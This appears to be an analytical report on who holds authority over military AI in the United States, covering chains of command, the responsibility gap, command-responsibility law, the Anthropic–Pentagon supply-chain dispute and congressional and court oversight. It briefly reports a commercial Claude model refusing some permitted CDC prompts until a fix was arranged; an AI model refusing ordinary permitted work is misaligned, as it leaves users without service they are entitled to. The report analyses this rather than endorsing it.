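Orders to use force follow the operational chain of command, which by statute runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to a combatant commander, then through subordinate commanders to a unit and an operator. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises and may pass on orders, but commands no forces. There are eleven combatant commands. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) explains that some cover a region, such as Indo-Pacific Command, and others a function, such as transport. With the Secretary's approval, a combatant commander can set up a "sub-unified" command for a lasting mission, as in Korea, but it takes its authority from the parent command.

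The armed services are outside this chain of command. The Space Force recruits, trains and equips the crew of a missile-warning centre, while US Space Command directs the crew's operations.

A second, technical line of officials decides what software the crew has. Below the Secretary and his deputy, it includes the chief information officer, who sets the rules for networks and their security; the chief digital and AI office; the authorising officials who accept security risks; and the programme managers who buy and maintain systems. According to Breaking Defense, the AI office now comes under the Pentagon's chief technology officer. These officials have different superiors, so the technical line is less tidy than the operational one.

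Hegseth has tried to simplify the chain of command by putting individuals in charge. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), each of the seven leading projects in his January strategy has one accountable leader, who reports monthly to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer. Those leaders have demanding timelines, but being accountable for a late project is very different from being accountable for what the finished tool does in a war.

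In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), signed on 29 June, Hegseth put one manager in charge of smaller drones, most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone equipment, and the software for autonomy and swarming. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational testing and sets safety certification standards. The same official is responsible for getting drones to troops quickly and can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

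The manager may take charge of staff from other parts of the Pentagon, but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". He can therefore direct the engineers who prepare an attack drone but cannot order anyone to launch it. By early December his office had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Once the drones arrived, the operational chain of command had authority over their use.

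The two lines also meet inside individual headquarters. At Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, the commander signed the AI strategy and the chief information officer endorsed its implementation plan. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* adds that the plan calls for a governance board and requires staff to log every use of AI in an Air Force registry. Agreement is easier there than in a combat headquarters, where staff may need the tool during an attack.

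### When a commander wants a tool that nobody has cleared

Suppose the commander of the warning centre in the earlier example expects a regional missile attack within a week and wants the AI assistant running before then. The authorising official has refused because an assessor found a flaw that could let an intruder onto the network.

The commander cannot sign the authorisation, though she may well outrank the official who can. That official's power comes from an appointment in the technical line. If she connects the assistant without authorisation, she answers for both the breach of the rules and its consequences.

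She can ask for a conditional authorisation, perhaps on a separate computer with no link to the warning system. If that fails, she can take the dispute to someone with authority over both her and the official. That person may be her own superior if the official works for the same headquarters. Otherwise it could be the deputy secretary or the Secretary. The 2014 edition of the Pentagon's instruction on cyber risk allowed a system with serious unresolved weaknesses to run if the mission depended on it, but only if the chief information officer of the service or agency concerned consented and accepted the risk by name.

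The technical line therefore prevails until someone with authority over both lines overrules it. Overruling it has become easier since January, because the commander's superiors can also ask the Barrier Removal Board for a waiver.

The commander also has a veto, since she decides what the crew may use. Nobody in the technical line can order the crew to rely on the assistant, though her operational superiors can. Normally, the crew gets the assistant only if one person has judged it secure and another has judged it useful. This is a good arrangement, and it depends on the two people being free to disagree.

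### Can an AI hold delegated authority?

A superior who delegates authority lets a subordinate decide a class of cases, but can take that authority back and still answers for having given it. For example, a ship's captain has delegated authority if his rules of engagement let him shoot down incoming missiles without calling headquarters. Pre-delegation grants authority in advance, to take effect only if a stated condition arises, such as an attack that cuts communications. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to some senior commanders in case an attack left no time or means to reach him.

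The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), distinguishes two ways of managing the always/never problem. Under **assertive control**, leaders keep weapons locked or closely supervised so that nobody can use them without an explicit order, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may prevent any response. Under **delegative control**, commanders in the field can act on their own. Retaliation then remains possible even if the capital is lost, but there is a greater risk that someone fires without authority. Leaders have reason to prefer assertive control if they distrust their officers, and delegative control if they expect very little warning.

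A leader could write the conditions for a response into a program, which would need no order from the capital. The program would have no ambitions of its own, but it could follow its instructions in a situation that nobody had in mind when writing them. That risk would replace the one leaders face with officers, who may disobey.

A commander might tell a drone to attack any missile launcher in a valley if the drone loses its radio link. The link fails, and the drone finds a launcher parked beside a field hospital. A lieutenant with the same instructions would probably hold off, because he would understand their purpose. The drone will attack unless an engineer planned for hospitals or its training happened to cover the case.

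An agent built on a modern language model complicates this comparison because it can interpret a loosely worded goal, choose among several ways of reaching it and adjust when something unexpected happens. In practice, anyone who gives it a broad goal also gives it discretion, much like that of a junior officer.

Authority in a chain of command carries duties as well as discretion. The holder has to refuse unlawful orders, report what happened and face discipline for abusing the position. Engineers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but other engineers can remove that training, and switching the model off doesn't punish anyone. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the legal duties of distinction and proportionality fall on persons, not on weapons. Together with NSPM-11's "succession of individuals", this means that an AI can only carry out authority that a person has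 already exercised.

Whoever sets the conditions under which an AI agent acts has decided every case that falls within them, earlier and with less information than someone at the scene would have. The order "Attack this radar before noon" settles the target and the deadline. A person who tells an agent to "defend the base" leaves nearly everything open, and is legally responsible for choices he has barely thought about.

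*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes this shift on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, software gathers data and recommends, and a person decides. By the fourth, the software selects and acts within a defined set of missions, and human authority has moved "upstream" into design and authorisation. At the fifth, people supervise strategy but play no part when the system acts. The scale is conceptual and not based on measurements, but it helps explain why the people who approve a system have to answer for more as its autonomy grows.

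### The responsibility-gap argument

Two philosophers have argued that nobody would be to blame for what some machines do. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a version of the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
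2. A learning system works out its own rules from examples or experience, so its designers can neither predict nor control everything it does.
3. The commander who sends it and the operator who watches it are in no better position than the designers.
4. The machine itself is not a fit object of blame, since it cannot be punished in any meaningful sense.
5. So when such a system does something terrible that nobody intended, there may be no one whom it is fair to blame.

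Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could make unexpected choices, and the commander gave no order to kill prisoners. Sparrow also believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

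Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. Engineers often fix a model's weights before release, which removes some of that unpredictability, but the model can still respond strangely to inputs unlike those in its training data.

The first premise is the weakest, because it does not specify what a person has to foresee. Suppose a program wrongly labels two in every 100 civilian lorries as military, and a commander uses it to classify 500 civilian lorries. She should expect about ten wrong labels. She cannot know which ten, but if she lets crews strike on the label alone, she has chosen to accept those errors, and it is fair to hold her responsible for them. People blame drunk drivers on the same basis, although no driver knows whom he will hit.

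Sparrow considers this reply and accepts that commanders already answer for artillery that may go astray, but he thinks it becomes unfair to hold them responsible as a machine's choices depend less and less on their orders. The lorry example suggests that he gives up on commanders' responsibility too early. A commander who knows that she cannot predict a weapon's choices can decide not to use it.

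Her responsibility is harder to establish if nobody has measured the error rate, or if the enemy has repainted its lorries since the test. Then it depends on whether she should have asked for better tests. If every reasonable test would have missed the fault, no one is to blame, just as no one is to blame when a shell falls short because of a hidden defect. So there is a responsibility gap, but it is narrower than the argument implies, because it covers only harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. AI could make such cases more common, but there is no good public evidence on how much.

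### What the law requires of a commander

In everyday speech, command responsibility means that the person in charge answers for whatever happens. The law of war uses the term more narrowly, for a superior's liability when subordinates commit crimes. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contain the main treaty rules. Under Article 86 and the case law of international courts, a superior is liable if three conditions hold:

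- The superior had effective control over the subordinate, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime.
- The superior knew, or had information that should have led to the conclusion, that the subordinate was committing the breach or was about to.
- The superior did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the rules, stop violations they become aware of, and report offenders or start proceedings against them where appropriate. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court applies a stricter test of knowledge, making military commanders liable if they "should have known". The United States is not a party to either treaty, but it has applied a form of the doctrine since an American commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945.

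The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI badly because it presupposes a human subordinate who commits a crime. If an operator uses a targeting program to attack civilians on purpose, the commander has the usual duties. But a program has no intentions and cannot commit a war crime. If it mislabels a bus and the operator honestly believes the label, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent.

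Article 57 of the Protocol also places duties directly on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive. Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. An American tribunal used that approach in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly expected a Soviet advance, but the tribunal found his belief reasonable given what he knew.

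The information available to a commander who uses an AI tool includes test results, known error rates and complaints from operators. A reasonable commander would find out what the tool was tested on, how those conditions differ from the present ones and whether the supplier has changed the model since the tests. She would also look for evidence about the target that did not come from the tool, and stop using the tool when reports of errors accumulate. She can do this without understanding the model's weights, just as she can lawfully use a missile without being able to design its guidance system.

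An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional debate, illustrates how difficult this is in practice. It imagines an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 in the morning. An ally's model produced the recommendation with a confidence of 0.94, and an intelligence team she has never met built the file on the target. She has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for her legal officer to advise her. She has to ask him whether they are applying the ally's standard or Australia's.

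The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not answer that question. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for AI call for clear human responsibility. All three leave the same basic law in force, but they imply different training and procedures. The Australian commander answers under Australian law and cannot use an ally's standard as an excuse. Among other remedies, the article suggests that a second officer approve the riskier AI-recommended strikes and that the legal officer first ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

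Legal duties do not guarantee that anyone stands trial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation blamed human errors and equipment failures, including a targeting system that first directed the crew to an empty field. Sixteen people received administrative punishments. No one was criminally charged, and the command said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. No AI was involved, but responsibility was still spread thinly across many small failures.

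### Dividing responsibility in advance

One way to prevent that is to decide before deployment who answers for which failure. Annett and Giordano, who identify "diffusion of responsibility" as the main danger of their fourth level, propose fixed points at which a person must approve before the system escalates, outputs that users can interpret, and decision logs that investigators can audit. They have not tested the scheme, but its logic is sound, because people can be blamed only if they had knowledge and power, and a designer can make sure particular people have both.

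The warning-centre assistant shows what such a division might look like. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, it overlooks a sensor's three false tracks, so the crew reports a false launch as credible.

| Why the answer was wrong | Who could have prevented it | What would put that person at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had tested the assistant in live alerts | The centre's commander | Allowing its use in alerts without asking how often it missed records |
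| The supplier had replaced the model | The authorising official | Accepting the change without telling the centre |
| The assistant could not search one set of logs | The owner of the data | Cutting access without warning users that the records were incomplete |
| A crew member saw the three tracks in another log and kept quiet | The crew member | Having time to speak up and not doing so |
| The model failed in a way that sound tests had not revealed | Nobody | No fault |

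The last row shows what remains of the responsibility gap. Even in that case, a government can explain the error, repair the system and compensate victims without finding a guilty person. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual soldier is to blame.

Dividing duties this way can go wrong if each person uses the others' duties as an excuse to neglect their own. The authorising official may assume that the commander will test the assistant, while the commander assumes that the official already has. Someone therefore has to answer for the whole arrangement, and the obvious candidate is the lowest-ranking person with authority over everyone in the table. For the warning centre, that person may be far up the chain of command, because two lines of authority are involved.

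### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command that Hegseth announced on 30 September could bring those lines together. It would be led by a four-star officer and would be the first new combatant command since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component command under it.

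In April Hegseth told Congress to expect a sub-unified command, which would have answered to an existing combatant commander. The plan has since grown into a full combatant command, which answers directly to the Secretary. The planned command is separate from the similarly named Autonomous Warfare Command, which the head of U.S. Southern Command created in April for his own operations (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

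Hegseth gave the preparatory work, called Project Agincourt, to the drone portfolio manager's office. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* names its two leaders as Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. According to Vincent, they report directly to Hegseth, whereas the June memo had the portfolio manager report to the deputy secretary.

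On 30 November West and Strasiser issued a one-page planning memo. It set a deadline of 4 December for guidance to the forces and for instructions to the services on careers in robotics. They are to consult Congress about powers over purchasing by 31 December and send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January.

The memo sets the timetable and states that the mission is approved, but it leaves open the main question of authority, which is whether the command has an operational role as well as a technical one. The mission statement directs the command to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed systems, which is work for the technical line, and to "deliver persistent combat power", which sounds operational. Hegseth has described the command as the Pentagon's main buyer of autonomous technology and has talked of merging procurement with operations.

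Mark Cancian, a defence analyst quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*, points out that combatant commands normally operate forces. He would prefer an agency that develops drones and hands them to the services, and thinks having a distant headquarters run every service's drone operations would be a very bad idea. If the new command operated a drone over the Pacific in support of Indo-Pacific Command and carried out a mistaken strike, investigators would have to establish whose operation it was before they could assign blame.

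Combining the two lines under one commander would have an advantage, because a single officer would answer for both the quality of a drone and its use. But that officer would also be judging the safety of equipment he was in a hurry to use. Unlike the warning-centre commander in the earlier example, the head of the new command might be able to overrule the authorising official, depending on whether he inherits the portfolio manager's powers over testing and certification.

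Congress could settle this by statute. Federal law has long let the President establish combatant commands, as Trump did with Space Command, so Vincent may overstate the need for Congress in reporting that a new one requires statutory authorisation. Special powers to buy equipment are different, and Congress gave Special Operations Command its own. Under the planning memo's fallback, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has, so the new commander could not receive any that Hegseth lacks.

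Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that Senate committee members settled on a similar command in June, partly to give the Pentagon guardrails and authority over testing. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* found that the Senate's defence bill had been stalled since July, and in December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported signs of doubt from the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January. West and Strasiser are due to finish consulting the outgoing chairmen three days earlier.

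## Limits set by suppliers, legislatures and courts

Congress, the courts and the companies that build military AI are outside the chain of command, so they cannot order a unit to fire or to hold fire. They can still restrict how the armed forces use a model. A supplier can do this through its terms of sale, Congress through statutes and funding, and a court by ruling that an official broke the law. Suppliers' terms were tested most severely in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted one of its AI suppliers over two conditions of use.

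### The uses that Anthropic refused

The company was Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the uncontested facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for those versions allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

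For a long time the Pentagon saw no danger in these bans. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed the company to a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

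In his January AI strategy, Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

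Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men posted their announcements on social media and gave the Pentagon six months to move to other suppliers.

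Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, afterwards wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation a day later. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one himself, although he was also negotiating the contract. He described the company as hostile and the risk as unacceptable. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a deal: "I think we are very close here."

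### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The laws have similar purposes, but their definitions of a supply-chain risk differ by a few words, and that difference affected the outcome of both cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
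| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which does not fit a contractor that states its terms openly.

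The government had also dropped its most alarming allegation. In March, Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut that evidence. By the summer, government lawyers were instead arguing that a future version might arrive "poisoned".

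In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Central to Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion was the reasoning that a company "manipulates" a model's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

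Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the judges also relied on Anthropic's ability to supply updates and on times when Claude had refused government tasks. The California record describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

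Katsas's reading fits the words of section 4713, which does not mention adversaries. But it also covers all the large AI companies, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and so manipulate their products in this sense. Only the Pentagon's own judgement then separates a risky supplier from an acceptable one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

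On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the circuit had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

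The designation under section 4713 remains in effect, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as binding despite the injunction in California. The designation does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April.

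### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, none of whom had raised the same concerns. Most of those vendors have not published their terms. OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, published extracts from its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

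Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare applied even where the law allowed such warfare. OpenAI's limit applies only where another rule already requires human control. It may therefore exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says its contract refers to the directive as it stood in 2023, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. However, the 2023 version already lets senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets.

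OpenAI's technical conditions may matter more. It said it would supply models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and involve staff with security clearances. A model that runs only in the cloud cannot steer a drone that has lost its radio link. In a staff memo reported by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, but the published wording on weapons partly supports his criticism.

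### Who can repair a faulty model

The Pentagon feared that a company could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system in military use, and NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to do so. Claude Gov already largely meets this requirement. According to evidence that Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed model is static, and engineers have to train a complete replacement because they cannot patch it like ordinary software. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations. Anthropic cannot see military users' prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring program gives them.

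The invented warning-centre assistant from the earlier sections shows what a repair involves. The supplier learns from a hospital that its model skips records with dates in an unusual format. The centre's duty logs use the same format.

1. The supplier cannot change the model at the centre, so it warns the Pentagon.
2. Someone at the Pentagon works out which units use that model, which the supplier may not know.
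3. The centre's commander decides whether to stop using the assistant, restrict it or carry on.
4. The supplier trains a replacement, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it.
5. The authorising official accepts the new model, and the crew learns how its mistakes differ from the old one's.

The drawback of the rule is step three, which prevents a supplier from withdrawing a model even if it is certain that the model is dangerous. Makers of military aircraft are in much the same position. They can warn of a cracked part, but the service decides whether to ground the fleet. The arrangement is defensible because only the commander knows how much harm losing the tool would do during an attack. It fails if the supplier's warning reaches a contracts office but not the commander. Senators have proposed an incident-reporting programme for AI suppliers, which could give such warnings a definite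 route.

The ban on secret changes helps the crew, who need to know when their experience of the old model no longer applies.

"Degrade" is harder to apply. A supplier might retrain the model to answer "the records are incomplete" where it used to guess. The crew would get fewer answers but make fewer mistakes. An engineer would call that a repair, but an official who wanted an answer every time could call it a restriction, and under Katsas's reading of section 4713 the supplier's motive would not settle the question. OpenAI's safety software raises the same problem because software that can block a request can also degrade a service. A cautious supplier therefore has an incentive to leave such a flaw alone or ask for written consent before fixing it, though there is no public evidence that any has done so.

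### Should suppliers set limits at all?

The case against supplier limits does not depend on how Anthropic behaved. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, states part of it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. (Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government in Washington.) In full, the argument runs:

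1. An elected government decides how to use force, and voters can remove it.
2. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use takes part of that decision away from people whom voters can remove.
3. The law already forbids the uses that ought to be off limits.
4. So the armed forces should accept no limit from a supplier beyond the law itself.

The premise about elections is correct as a comparison between governments and companies, since nobody elected Amodei. But voters can judge only what they hear about, and the Pentagon has not published its new targeting doctrine or any revision of Directive 3000.09. This secrecy weakens the claim that elections are a sufficient check, though it doesn't transfer the government's authority to a company.

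Whether a supplier can take a decision away from a military buyer depends on what the supplier can physically do. Anthropic's bans gave it little veto over the Pentagon because they were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see whether the Pentagon was breaking them, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

There is some evidence, however, that a supplier's terms can constrain the Pentagon. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon would have had to call a company official during an attack. Hegseth also allowed six months to change suppliers,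 which suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. A contractual limit constrains a buyer more when there is no substitute. The Pentagon has since cleared more companies for classified networks, so any one supplier's terms now matter less.

Existing law does not sufficiently limit autonomous weapons, despite the claim that it does. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no American statute requires a person to approve each conventional strike. The more detailed limits are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary can rewrite and his deputy can waive. Hegseth's promise to stay within the law therefore depends partly on rules he controls. Many laws govern surveillance, but they leave gaps. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of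 these records into profiles of individuals, which once required too many analysts to be practical.

Defenders of supplier limits rightly point to those gaps in the law, but the gaps don't give a company a mandate to fill them. Another supplier might refuse to let its model help defend a country its owners dislike. People who welcome Anthropic's limits because they agree with them therefore need a reason that would also apply to limits they strongly oppose.

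The maker's knowledge of its model is a better reason to let it set limits. Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails, and Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A limit based on such knowledge should be open to testing, and it should lapse once the model proves reliable. This reason supports the ban on autonomous warfare, which Anthropic presented as a judgement about Claude's current ability. It gives less support to the ban on surveillance, because the main objection to surveillance would be stronger if the model did it flawlessly. The maker also lacks some relevant knowledge that the Pentagon has, because it cannot see the prompts soldiers write or the conditions in which they use the model.

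Freedom of contract allows Anthropic to refuse to sell on terms it dislikes and, as Lin stressed, allows the Pentagon to choose any AI vendor it wants. The same principle counts heavily against Hegseth's order that defence contractors drop Anthropic even from work unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised extending the order to such work.

Given all this, a narrow kind of supplier limit is still defensible if both sides sign it in advance and it depends on what tests show the model can do. Requiring officers to ask a company's permission during an operation is not defensible. Neither is a blanket demand for "any lawful use", because the buyer writes some of the rules that define what is lawful.

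### What Congress has required

If the main objection to limits set by suppliers is that nobody elected them, Congress is the obvious body to set limits instead. So far, it has mostly required the Pentagon to report to it. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and to explain why. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed, including any for which officials waived the senior review.

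The 30-day rule applies to the revision due in September. If Hegseth has signed a new text without publishing it, he should by law have told the committees by now.

Reporting is a limited check because the Pentagon does not need the committees' consent. A deputy secretary can waive the review and field the weapon before any member has read about it. The directive also does not cover software that ranks targets, so officials have no waivers to report for it. It is unclear whether the reporting duty would cover a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board.

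The fiscal 2027 defence bill could change what Congress controls. The House committee's plan would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, but the secretary would still write the directive. A statute requiring human approval of certain strikes would be stronger, because neither the secretary nor the board could waive it. Senate committee members favour a command for autonomous systems, which would change who checks the equipment but would not limit its use.

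Neither provision was law in early December, and the Senate's bill was stalled. Any bill that has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and the incoming Democratic majorities would have to start again. They could adopt stricter language, but President Trump, who has rejected the idea that AI needs guardrails, could veto it.

Legislators elsewhere have mostly not regulated military AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Britain relies on Ministry of Defence policy rather than legislation.

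### What a court can review

American judges readily review whether an official followed a statute or violated someone's constitutional rights. Judge Lin could examine the supply-chain designation because it was a purchasing decision that had a written record and had harmed a company. But her order neither requires the Pentagon to use Claude nor prevents it from lawfully ending its contracts.

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start, and in April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Neither court needed to decide, or tried to decide, whether Claude was safe enough to choose targets.

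Courts rarely rule on the use of force itself. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the owners of a Sudanese factory destroyed by American missiles sued over the government's claim that the factory was linked to terrorism. The full D.C. Circuit dismissed the case as a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act, on which Lin based part of her ruling, excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war. Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy and gives outsiders no right to sue if officials ignore it. Courts-martial can try individual soldiers, but only commanders and military prosecutors can bring the charges.

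Secrecy also makes it harder to sue. A plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance could not sue, because they could not prove it was certain to happen. Someone who suspects that a classified model has put them on a list would face the same problem. The warning-centre assistant is even harder to challenge. No court would hear a complaint that it might mislead a crew, because no plaintiff could show an injury until a false warning had caused harm.

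## How an AI's permissions are set and enforced

Permissions can stop an AI program from opening a file if engineers enforce them in the systems that hold the files. Contracts, statutes and court orders can forbid a use of AI, but they can't block the program's access. A permission specifies which identity may perform which action on which resource, under what conditions and until when. For example, the hypothetical warning-centre assistant might have permission to read maintenance records on behalf of a Sergeant Lee while she is on duty, until 18:00 today.

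A computer can check such a rule automatically. When a request arrives, the system looks for a stored permission that matches the identity, action and resource, then checks that its conditions hold and that it has not expired. If no permission passes these checks, the system refuses the request, a policy security engineers call "deny by default". The alternative is to list every forbidden act in advance, which cannot work for software that may take actions its owners never thought of.

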